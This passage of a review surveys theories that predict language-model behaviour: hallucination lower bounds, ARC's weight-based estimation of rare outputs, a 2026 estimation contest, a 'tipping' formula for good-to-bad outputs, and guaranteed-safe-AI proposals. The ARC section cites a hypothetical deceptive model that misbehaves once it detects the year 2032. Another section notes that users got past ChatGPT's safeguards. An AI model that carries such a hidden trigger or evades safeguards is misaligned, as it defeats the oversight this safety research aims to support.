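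Suppose that a million posts each describe one lunch, half of them report a fact that appears nowhere else, and there are a million false statements for each true one. With δ at 1%, the last two terms of the bound are 0.0003 and 0.0062. A perfectly calibrated model must then produce false statements at least 49% of the time. If the miscalibration is 0.2, this minimum falls to 29%. For the ten documents above, the last term alone exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no information.

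The result doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn. It also doesn't explain why models invent references to well-known articles, which usually appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that such errors have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

### Telling true statements from false ones

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They also connected it to the problem of classifying statements as true or false. Take a list in which half the entries are true statements, drawn as in the training text, and half are plausible errors, picked uniformly from E possibilities. A program labels a statement true if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then

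error rate ≥ 2 × share mislabelled − T/E − calibration gap

where T is the number of true statements. The calibration gap is the difference between how often the model's output and the training text contain statements above the threshold.

To see why the bound holds, suppose the program labels a tenth of the errors true. The model gives each of these errors a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least a tenth of its output. Suppose also that a tenth of the training text consists of true statements below the 1/E threshold. A calibrated model then puts a tenth of its output below the threshold. True statements can account for at most T/E of that, and the rest must be errors. In this example, the program has mislabelled 10% of the list, and the model's error rate is at least 20% − T/E.

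The new version also gives useful results for birthdays, for which there are only 364 wrong answers to each right one. In the 2023 theorem, the term 3r/δ would be 0.82, which makes the limit vacuous in most cases. The 2025 theorem for arbitrary facts states that, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ once-only share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap

where N is the number of training examples. If N is 100 million and 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated model must give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. The researchers also describe a calibrated model whose error rate in this case would be at most 20.1%, so the limit is fairly tight.

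### Tests that reward guessing

Both theorems concern base models, meaning models trained only to predict text. Later training can teach a model to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing always gives a better expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

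They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 90% sure then has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points from answering, the same as from declining, so answering is better only when its confidence is above 90%. For a target of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of three points, although the paper lists two. According to Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, a follow-up study in *Nature* recommends such open scoring rules.

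The argument about scores establishes which behaviour the tests reward, but not how much of the hallucination in released models comes from those tests. Measuring that would take an experiment that trains models under both scoring rules.

### Objections to the lower limits

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. Their counterexample is a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. Because the program doesn't reproduce the statistics of its training text, its calibration gap is large and the theorem permits an error rate of zero. Vempala nevertheless calls hallucinations "inevitable" in the Georgia Tech article, which the theorems support only for calibrated models and certain types of facts.

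What these bounds imply for real models therefore depends largely on whether the models are calibrated. The 2025 paper gives a reason to expect base models to be calibrated. If the calibration gap isn't zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss, so training should remove the gap. The paper also cites measurements in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But those measurements come from multiple-choice questions, while the theorems concern statements that a model generates. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that calibration on generated statements may be infeasible to measure, because there are a huge number of ways to express the same fact.

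Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts appear only once even in a collection the size of the web, because meeting notes and personal posts contain many unremarkable details that nobody repeats. The assumption that the training text is free of errors is less of a problem, since a model may copy mistakes in real text, which would tend to raise the error rate.

The limit doesn't determine which answers are wrong. In the birthday example, a model might be right about everyone it has read about and wrong about nearly everyone else, and still have an average error rate of about 20%. The theorem also assumes that each person comes up as often in users' questions as in the training examples. Users who ask only about celebrities may see almost no errors, while a genealogist who asks about obscure ancestors may see mostly errors.

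## Estimating a network's average output from its weights

Proofs about small transformers give loose bounds because they rely on worst-case assumptions about everything left unexplained, and sampling reveals little about events too rare to appear in the sample. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is looking for ways to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Such an estimate would not come with a guarantee for any particular network.

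### Presuming independence

The calculations use an assumption that ARC calls the presumption of independence. The estimate treats two events as independent until somebody finds a connection between them, and then changes to include that connection.

Prime numbers are a good example. Near a billion, about one whole number in 20.7 is prime. If primes were independent, two numbers that differ by 2 would both be prime about once in 20.7² cases, or once in 429. But if a number is odd, so is the number two above it, which doubles the estimate to one in 215. The same reasoning about divisibility by 3 multiplies the estimate by 3/4, and divisibility by 5 multiplies it by 15/16. The corrections for larger primes quickly become tiny. Together, all the corrections give about one in 325, which agrees closely with actual counts. The calculation doesn't prove that divisibility is the only connection that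 matters.

Applied to a network, the presumption is that small unexplained effects cancel, as random errors would. This avoids compounding worst cases, which loosened the bounds in Gross and colleagues' proofs, but it gives an estimate rather than a bound.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let M be a type of network with weights θ, and let it take two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The aim is to estimate the network's mean output over x for a given context. According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε

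mean over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − mean over x of M(c, x)]² ≤ ε² × mean over c of the variance of M(c, x)

The estimator may take at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has roughly enough time for 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as an average of 10,000 samples. The context is included because the explanation could otherwise just contain the answer.

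G must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. ARC's working rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, suppose a function equals +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. To estimate its average over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, someone tests 1,000 of them and gets +1 for 520 and −1 for 480. Sampling gives 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the untested values sum to zero, so it gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

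The mechanistic estimate is much closer here because numbers with an even number of prime factors and numbers with an odd number balance almost exactly. If nearly all numbers had an even number of prime factors, the estimate would stay near zero, even after 1,000 even cases in a row, until someone supplied an explanation for the imbalance.

### Cumulant propagation

The principle also has a version for random networks, in which the context is the full set of weights and there is no explanation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied this version for MLPs in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Each network takes n independent standard Gaussian numbers as input. Each of its L hidden layers multiplies its input by an n-by-n matrix and applies a nonlinear function, usually ReLU. A final matrix produces n outputs. The weights are random with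 variance 2/n, a common starting point for training.

Here the program receives the weights of a single network and estimates the network's mean outputs over random inputs without running it. Most theory about wide random networks instead fixes an input and averages over many networks.

The program works with cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, including three-way dependencies between neurons' values. In a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants from the third order up are zero, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian.

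The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. The program starts with the inputs, whose means are 0, variances are 1 and all other cumulants are 0. At each matrix W, it calculates the new cumulants exactly from the old ones. For example, means μ and covariances Σ become Wμ and WΣWᵀ. At each nonlinear function, it approximates the new cumulants by starting from a Gaussian with the same means and covariances and correcting for the higher cumulants. After the last matrix, it returns the means.

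### One layer by hand

Suppose that the first matrix produces 100 independent standard Gaussian numbers. ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, so the mean of each becomes

∫ z · exp(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

where z runs from 0 to infinity. The mean square is 0.5, half of what it was before, and the variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341.

A neuron in the next layer adds up the 100 results, 60 of them with a weight of 0.1 and 40 with a weight of −0.1. Its mean is 20 × 0.1 × 0.399 = 0.798. Its variance is 100 × 0.01 × 0.341 = 0.341, which makes its standard deviation 0.584. A sum of many small independent terms is nearly Gaussian, so the mean after the second ReLU is approximately

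μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) ≈ 0.8209

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation, φ the standard Gaussian density and Φ the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below a given value.

The sum isn't exactly Gaussian, because a ReLU's output is lopsided. That output has a third cumulant of 0.326, which gives the sum a third cumulant of 20 × 0.1³ × 0.326, or about 0.0065. Correcting for the third and fourth cumulants lowers the estimate slightly, from 0.8209 to 0.8203. The correction is small only because the layer is wide. If a neuron just subtracts one ReLU output from another, the Gaussian approximation gives a mean of 0.329 after the next ReLU, while the exact mean is 0.282.

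Neurons in a random network also aren't quite independent. With 100 inputs, the correlation between two neurons is typically about 0.1, positive or negative. ReLU cuts a small covariance to about a quarter, so 0.1 becomes 0.025. Across thousands of pairs, these covariances would typically change the variance of 0.341 by about a tenth and the final mean by about 0.005. This change in the mean is several times the correction for lopsidedness, so covariances should be tracked first.

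The rule of one quarter fails for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. The rule would give 0.25 instead of 0.341, and widening the layer wouldn't reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms separately. When K is odd, they also track one summary number from the next order up. Without these two changes, the program's error stopped falling as networks got wider, and the program did worse than sampling.

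### What the theorem covers

One run of a network with width n and fixed depth takes about n² operations, so sampling needs about n²/ε² operations for a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the simplest version of their algorithm matches this up to a constant factor. Their best version takes about n/ε² operations. For a width of 1,000 and a mean squared error of 10⁻⁹, that means 10¹² operations instead of 10¹⁵, ignoring constants. This version needs fewer operations because it builds the table of third-order cumulants, which has n³ entries, from factors with only about n² entries. Tables of higher-order cumulants shrink in the same way.

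The theorem applies to networks of a fixed depth as their width grows without limit, and the constants may depend heavily on the depth. The faster version also requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². The proofs cover only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although the researchers expect more work would extend them to most common activation functions.

The error in the theorem is an average over random weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network. If the squared error averages E, at most 1% of networks can have a squared error above 100E, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones. It also doesn't give a value for E at any particular width.

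### Measured accuracy

The evidence for ReLU networks is experimental. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, comparing the estimates with averages over 17 billion samples. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, it was usually 10 to 100 times smaller. In the best cases, the method matched sampling's accuracy with under 1/100 of the operations. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

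These figures count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, sampling was often faster, because nobody had optimised the new programs for real hardware.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly fit this. Under this scaling, with K = 3, doubling the depth multiplies the squared error by eight, and doubling the width divides it by eight. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth, so at any given width, sampling is more accurate than this method once the network is deep enough. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

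### Rare outputs

ARC cares most about events that sampling would miss. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a trigger could be almost absent from today's inputs but common in later ones.

A calculation from the weights gives a probability even for an event that nobody has observed. If a neuron's value is Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, it exceeds 3 about three times in ten million. But small errors have a large effect this far from the mean. If the standard deviation were actually 0.63, the probability would be more than three times as high.

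Wu and colleagues tested this on 205 random networks with four hidden layers of width 256, estimating how often values in the last hidden layer exceed 3. With K = 3, their program took about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 samples. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, which is 100 times smaller than 1/5,695. It beat sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

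If none of 5,695 samples showed the event, a Clopper-Pearson interval would put its probability below about 0.09% with 99% confidence. That limit is hundreds of times higher than two in a million, but it is valid for any network, trained or not, whereas the estimate from the weights has no stated confidence level.

For transformers, the evidence so far is less favourable to ARC's approach. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested models of one to four layers. They chose tokens that almost never get the highest logit and estimated how often each one does when the input tokens are drawn at random from a known distribution.

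One group of methods, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary samples and estimates the rare token's probability from the tail. The other, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely and samples them more often than they occur in the input distribution. It then weights the samples to correct for this, so an input sampled 1,000 times too often counts for 1/1,000 each time. Both groups did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

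The winning methods therefore still ran the model and looked for inputs that trigger the behaviour. They fail if the trigger is too hard to find. For example, a model could show the behaviour only when its input contains the prime factors of a number that nobody can factorise yet.

### Training on the estimate

An estimate calculated from the weights changes smoothly as the weights change, so a developer could train a network to reduce the estimate. ARC calls this mechanistic training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using sampled inputs, so if a disastrous output is rare enough, it may never occur in training, and training then does nothing to discourage it. Training the network to reduce a good estimate of that output's probability would discourage it even without an example.

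Wu and colleagues tried a small version by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. Training on the estimate worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their estimates are reliable only for random weights, and a network's weights stop being random as it learns.

### The 2026 estimation contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a platform for programming competitions, ran a public contest in 2026 to improve on these algorithms. Entrants wrote programs that receive the weights of random ReLU networks and estimate the mean values in the last layer within a fixed number of operations. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

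The first phase used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then switched to networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. Under the conjectured formula, the error depends on depth divided by width, which fell from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64 in the second. The four-layer networks of width 256 in the original experiments also had a ratio of 1/64.

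*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that cumulant methods failed at 32 layers. The gain from the organisers' third-order program fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. An error in one layer's mean passes to the next almost undiminished, so errors accumulate across layers.

Entrants also improved sampling. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so a program can account for the length of the input exactly and average only over directions. Two teams replaced random directions with the same set of 66,048 evenly spread ones. Another team combined sampling with cumulants. It calculated the mean values at layer 6 from the weights, and if the sampled values at that layer were too high or too low, it adjusted its final estimate to compensate. This cut the variance by a factor of 2.39. The survey covers only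 entrants who had published their methods, which excludes the leaders on the public scoreboard.

Cumulant methods did much better on the wider networks of the second phase. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry that ranked tenth on 10 September, with code written by Claude under the entrant's direction. The published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, but the entry used about a quarter of it. Its squared error was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ for the organisers' second-order program. On the contest's score, which multiplies the error by the share of the budget used, it beat sampling by a factor of about 200. One shortcut, which treats part of the fourth-order information as a multiple of the covariances, halved the error with almost no extra computation, though the entrant doesn't know why it works.

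### From random weights to trained transformers

The conjectured formula is for random MLPs, and training makes a network's weights far from random. The ratio of depth to width would not by itself rule out applying the formula to large language models. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers and vectors of length 12,288, a ratio of 1/128.

The high-order cumulants are small enough to ignore in a wide random network, but a few of them may be essential in a trained one. Suppose that two neurons each take the value +1 or −1 at random, and that a third, after training, outputs their product. All three means and all the covariances are zero, so a second-order method treats the neurons as independent and estimates that all three equal +1 in 1/8 of cases, when the correct share is 1/4. Tracking third-order cumulants would fix this error, but the same problem recurs with products of more neurons, and tracking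 every cumulant of every order is infeasible. The leftover matrices in Gross and colleagues' trained attention head were a milder case of this problem, since they weren't entirely random.

As a solution, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which high-order cumulants matter. A second program would watch the training, as in ARC's reply to the obfuscation argument, and update the advice after every step. ARC compares this to proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each update as the step to the next case. The plan relies on ARC's "no-coincidence principle", the belief that if a network behaves very differently from a heuristic estimate, there must be a structural reason that someone could point out.

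It isn't clear what form the advice should take. One idea is to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. Another is to use short programs that generate the weights. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned entirely by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine its weights. That description is very short, but using it means repeating the training. ARC suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

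Another gap is that a model's weights can't be used to calculate how common different inputs are in practice, such as how often people ask for help with homework. ARC therefore accepts that it must learn about the inputs from samples. It would still analyse the model itself mechanistically, because training may have shaped the model, but not the inputs, to look good to its developers.

Knowing even a little about the inputs can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose x is Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 0, and we want to estimate the mean of ReLU(x). Averaging ReLU(x) over T samples gives a squared error of 0.341/T. Using the same samples to estimate the mean of x, then calculating the mean of ReLU(x) from that estimate, gives about 0.25/T. For the probability that x exceeds 3, the second method needs only about 1/69 as many samples as direct averaging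 to reach the same accuracy. These savings depend on x being Gaussian, and the prompts people write are unlikely to follow such a simple distribution.

Attention also needs new mathematics. Cumulant propagation has one rule for multiplying by fixed weights and another for applying a function to one number at a time. Neither rule covers multiplying or dividing varying numbers by each other, which attention does and which also makes it hard for verifiers. ARC mentions transformers as an extension it could ask academics to work on.

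### ARC's own doubts

Even a perfect estimator would need a mathematical definition of the outcome whose probability it estimates. ARC's researcher calls this the most neglected part of the programme, and also writes that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

*Returning to ARC*, by ARC's executive director, divides the programme into two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which the director gives a below 50% chance. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, the director thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

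## A formula for when a model's answer turns from good to bad

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a formula that is much simpler than ARC's calculation and that anyone can evaluate with a pocket calculator. It predicts how many acceptable words or sentences a model will produce before it switches to undesirable ones. They call this switch tipping. They derived the formula for a single attention head in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), and have since extended it to many layers and tested it on models with up to 12 billion weights.

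The formula divides the content of a conversation into a few groups, each represented by one vector. In most of the papers, A is neutral content, such as the question "Is the Earth flat?", B is desirable content ("The Earth is round"), D is undesirable content ("The Earth is flat") and C is anything else. Whoever applies the formula decides what counts as undesirable, which may include false, harmful, off-topic or repetitive text. A group can be a single token or a collection of sentences with similar meanings, whose vectors are averaged.

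### The tipping condition for one head

The simplified model has one attention head and no MLP, normalisation or position encoding. Its query, key and value matrices leave every vector unchanged, and it always picks the output with the highest score.

Suppose that the prompt is A and the model has produced n B's so far. The latest item is a B, so attention gives A a weight proportional to exp(A·B) and each B a weight proportional to exp(B·B). The head's output is the weighted average

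c = [exp(A·B) A + n exp(B·B) B] / [exp(A·B) + n exp(B·B)]

The model scores each group by the dot product of its vector with c. It switches to D when c·D exceeds c·B. The divisor is positive and the same on both sides, so it drops out, leaving

n exp(B·B) (B·D − B·B) > exp(A·B) (A·B − A·D)

The right-hand side measures how strongly the prompt favours B over D. The left-hand side measures how far the B's produced so far push the model toward D, and it grows with each new B if B·D is larger than B·B. Solving for n gives the tipping point:

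n* = (A·B − A·D) / (B·D − B·B) × exp(A·B − B·B)

rounded up to a whole number. If A·D is larger than A·B, the model produces D from the start. If A favours B and B·B is larger than B·D, it produces B forever. B·D can exceed B·B only if D's vector is longer than B's, so delayed tipping can't occur when all the vectors have the same length.

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, give an example with A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500). The dot products are A·B = 0.314, A·D = 0.171, B·B = 0.672 and B·D = 0.710. The formula gives 0.143/0.0377 × 0.699 = 2.65, so the model should produce three B's and then a D. Running the head step by step confirms this:

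| B's so far | Attention on A | Score for B | Score for D | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.314 | 0.171 | B |
| 1 | 41.1% | 0.525 | 0.488 | B |
| 2 | 25.9% | 0.580 | 0.571 | B |
| 3 | 18.9% | 0.605 | 0.608 | D |

After the first D, the model keeps producing D's because D·D is larger than D·B. After two B's, D's score trails by only 0.009, so a slightly different model could switch to D one step earlier.

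For a longer prompt, the formula sums one term per item. If the prompt contains A twice, the result doubles to 5.3 and the model produces six B's. Words whose vectors are at right angles to both B and D add nothing. Johnson and Huo expect "please" and "thank you" to be such words, and conclude that politeness has a negligible effect on tipping.

### Adding layers

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extended the derivation to any number of layers. If the prompt is A and everything since has been B, the vector at the last position is always a mixture of A and B, whatever the number of layers. With f as A's share of the mixture, the model tips when f falls to

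f = B·(D − B) / [(A − B)·(B − D)]

For the vectors in the example, this is 20.9%. In the table, A's share falls below that level with the third B. The single-head formula omits the residual stream. Including it in a one-layer model halves A's share, so the same vectors tip after a single B. Further layers mix more of the prompt back in and delay tipping again. In the simplified model, this delay levels off, and about five layers are enough to determine the tipping point of a model with up to 20 layers.

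This condition doesn't give n* directly, because A's share depends on the attention weights in every layer, which have to be computed first. For real models, Johnson and Huo's *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) therefore applies the single-head formula to vectors from the penultimate layer, as if the rest of the model were one "effective head". This leaves out the MLPs, normalisation and position encodings, merges all the heads into one, and reduces each sentence to an average vector.

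The choice of layer matters, since vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) follows a question about the flat Earth through the 36 layers of Pythia-12B. It tracks x = C·(D − B), where C is now the average vector of the conversation so far and a positive x favours D. The value of x was slightly negative in the first few layers, then turned positive and grew to 405 times its early size. For "What is the capital of France?", the corresponding quantity grew only 25-fold. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) reports growth of up to 617 times and argues that the layers build the arrangement of vectors that the single-head formula assumes. The formula therefore needs white-box access and nearly a full run of the model.

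The researchers argue that the omitted parts shift the tipping point without removing it. In one test, they added several attention heads, normalisation and an MLP to the toy example and tried 50 random settings of the weights. The bare head produced its first D at step 4, and the fuller version produced its first at step 5 in 40 of the 50 trials. However, the attention matrices were those of the simple model plus a little noise, so the test shows only that the result survives small changes. Trained weights may differ from the simple model by much more.

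### Tests on trained models

In February 2026 the researchers tested six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, each with 124 million to 410 million weights. The May paper added Pythia-12B. The tests used three questions ("Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?") and the control question about France. For each question, six fixed phrases defined B and another six defined D.

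The scoring measured only whether the formula predicted the right class (immediate or delayed tipping), not the right number of steps. A prediction of two sentences would count as correct even if the model tipped after 50.

| Test | Correct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, all cases | 16 of 18 | 13 of 18 for always predicting immediate tipping |
| Six models, without two borderline cases | 15 of 16 | 50% for guessing |
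| Seven models, all cases | 19 of 21 | 50% for guessing |
| Seven models, without two borderline cases | 18 of 19 | 50% for guessing |

Because most of the cases were immediate, the most informative comparison is with a rule that ignores the model, which got 13 of 18 right. The formula got 16 right. A method that is right 72% of the time would do at least that well about 9% of the time by luck. The cases also aren't independent, since they involve only three questions and related models.

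The scoring method weakens the evidence further. The researchers let the model generate one token and compute the vector of the lengthened text. If that vector's dot product with D is at least as large as its dot product with B, they predict immediate tipping. They count the model as having actually tipped at the first step where the same inequality holds. For immediate tipping, the prediction and the observation are the same calculation, so they always match.

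In a separate check that didn't use the vectors, the researchers had Claude label 704 sentences generated by the six smaller models as desirable or undesirable, and human labels matched. In 16 of 18 cases, these labels agreed with the vector-based measure on whether undesirable content appeared. Negation caused both exceptions, because the vector for "The Earth is not flat" is close to those for sentences that call it flat. The agreement suggests that the vectors capture something about meaning. But the "undesirable" label also covered off-topic and garbled sentences, so it doesn't measure harm alone.

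### What was fixed in advance

The researchers couldn't tune the formula to each result, because they used the same phrases for every model and didn't fit any parameters to the outputs. But the prediction uses the first generated token, so it isn't made entirely in advance. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, which covers a version published in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026, describes the formula as flagging undesirable outputs "before they happen". In these tests, though, the warning for immediate tipping comes after the first token, usually before the end of the sentence.

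A different set of phrases might also have reversed the prediction for many combinations of model and question. When the researchers resampled the six phrases in each group, the results for these combinations ranged from negative to positive.

The formula also assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring output. Randomness can change the pattern unexpectedly. In Llama 3.1 70B, output varied at temperature 0.2, got stuck on one type of content at 0.3 and 0.4, and turned noisy at 0.5. *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), a survey of 11 models, likewise found that more randomness in each token doesn't always make long outputs more disordered.

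### Evidence from chatbots and other researchers

The researchers can't read the vectors in commercial chatbots, so they look for patterns they would expect from the formula. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 1,200 replies that ChatGPT-4o gave to risky prompts. It found that 53% of them contained something harmful and that the rate varied by subject. Johnson and Huo consider this variation consistent with dot products that differ by subject, but many other explanations would fit equally well.

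A larger test uses chat logs that Stanford researchers collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Across 207,443 chatbot replies, the strongest predictor of an undesirable reply was the share of earlier content labelled undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7. An undesirable user message just before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7. The length of the conversation had no detectable effect. Johnson and Huo say they published predictions of this pattern 11 months before the logs appeared, but the main text of their April 2025 paper gives only the formula for a single response.

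They argue that a tendency to stay on one topic would make the first two odds ratios equal. That isn't clear, because a share measured over many messages indicates the topic more reliably than one message does, so it could predict better without any tipping mechanism. The analysis also uses the labels in the logs and no vectors, so it tests only an expected consequence of the formula.

*Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (Bhattacharjee and Lee, 2025) independently tests the underlying picture of attention, though not tipping times. Bhattacharjee and Lee used each of GPT-2's 144 heads to predict how far the model would favour a right answer over a wrong one on 20 factual prompts. The strongest correlation between a head's predictions and the model's actual preferences was −0.70, so that head tended to push against the answer the model favoured. If the heads were independent, the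 chance of at least one of the 144 showing such a strong correlation by luck would be roughly one in ten.

They also removed heads to see whether the output changed. On the prompt they tested, removing the best head moved the gap between the right and wrong answers only from −0.85 to −0.88. Removing a head with a low correlation moved it to −1.72. They conclude that the heads' effects depend heavily on context, which is a problem for a formula that merges all of them into one.

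### Three meanings of "exact"

For the simplified head, the formula exactly matches a step-by-step calculation for any vectors that meet its conditions. The April 2025 paper states that this holds for any prompt, but the derivation assumes that the latest item is a B, which isn't yet true when the model chooses its first output. With a prompt of several items, the user must check separately that B wins the first step. The formula also requires that no third group outscore B and D along the way.

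A formula could also be exact in the looser sense that it accurately predicts how real models behave. The tests offer limited support for this, and only for one choice between two classes in seven models, none of which is a current chatbot. They provide little evidence about n*.

None of the papers provides a guarantee with a stated error, which would be the strongest kind of result. The multi-layer equation is exact only without normalisation and the MLPs, and nobody has bounded the effect of putting them back. The papers report Clopper-Pearson intervals for the share of cases in each class, but the researchers picked the three questions by hand, so the intervals don't extend to new prompts.

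### The case for a simple law

Johnson and Huo compare their simplified picture of a language model to a paper plane, which leaves out most of modern aviation but still helps to explain flight. They write of the picture that "its simplicity is the point", and argue that adding all the missing parts would amount to rebuilding the AI. When Stambler and colleagues considered extending their proofs to more layers, they found that a bound covering every part of a deep model can be too loose to give any warning.

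The formula takes only a few extra dot products per token, so a program could recalculate it throughout a conversation, for any definition of good and bad content that someone can illustrate with phrases. A value of x near zero would mean the prediction is unreliable. The formula also suggests ways to delay tipping. In one example with small vectors, a prompt of two A's tips after two B's. Adding two items that point toward D reduces the number of B's to one, and adding two that point the opposite way increases it to four.

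The formula's usefulness as an alarm depends on how it compares with other methods that take little compute. The sign of x is already a simple classifier of the model's internal state, and developers could instead train a classifier on the same phrases or have a second model read the text. The papers don't report such a comparison. Unlike a classifier, the formula predicts the number of good outputs before the first bad one, so a stronger test would record that prediction for many new prompts before generating any text.

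## What researchers ask of a useful predictive theory

Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length and tightness, and ARC judges an estimate by whether it beats sampling. Both standards apply once someone has chosen a quantity to calculate. Other researchers start from what people need to know before relying on an AI system, and they disagree about whether knowing it requires a proof, an accurate estimate or only good tests.

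### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set the most demanding standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of powerful AI to demonstrate safety with numbers, much as makers of aircraft and medical devices must. In their proposal, a specification defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable, and a world model describes how the system's actions lead to effects. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. With a machine that makes DNA to order, for example, the world model would relate sequences to their biological effects, and the specification would limit the risk of harmful use.

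Dalrymple and colleagues accept as a guarantee a proof that failure is impossible, a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as the computation increases. The world model must still cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't meet this standard. OpenAI and outside experts tested ChatGPT for months, but users got past its safeguards within a day of its release. In the paper's simplest example of an empirical guarantee, a self-driving car travels a million miles without help, and the paper concludes that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This overstates the evidence, because a car that fails on average once per million miles has a 37% chance of travelling that far without a failure. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the car fails at most three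 times per million miles. The inference also assumes that other drivers won't change their behaviour, although they may drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars.

Some proponents want the law to require such guarantees. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, would outlaw artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as the law forbids selling drugs that lack them.

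### Whether anyone can specify and model harm

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Eliminating the software risk would lower a 50% risk of failure to about 40%.

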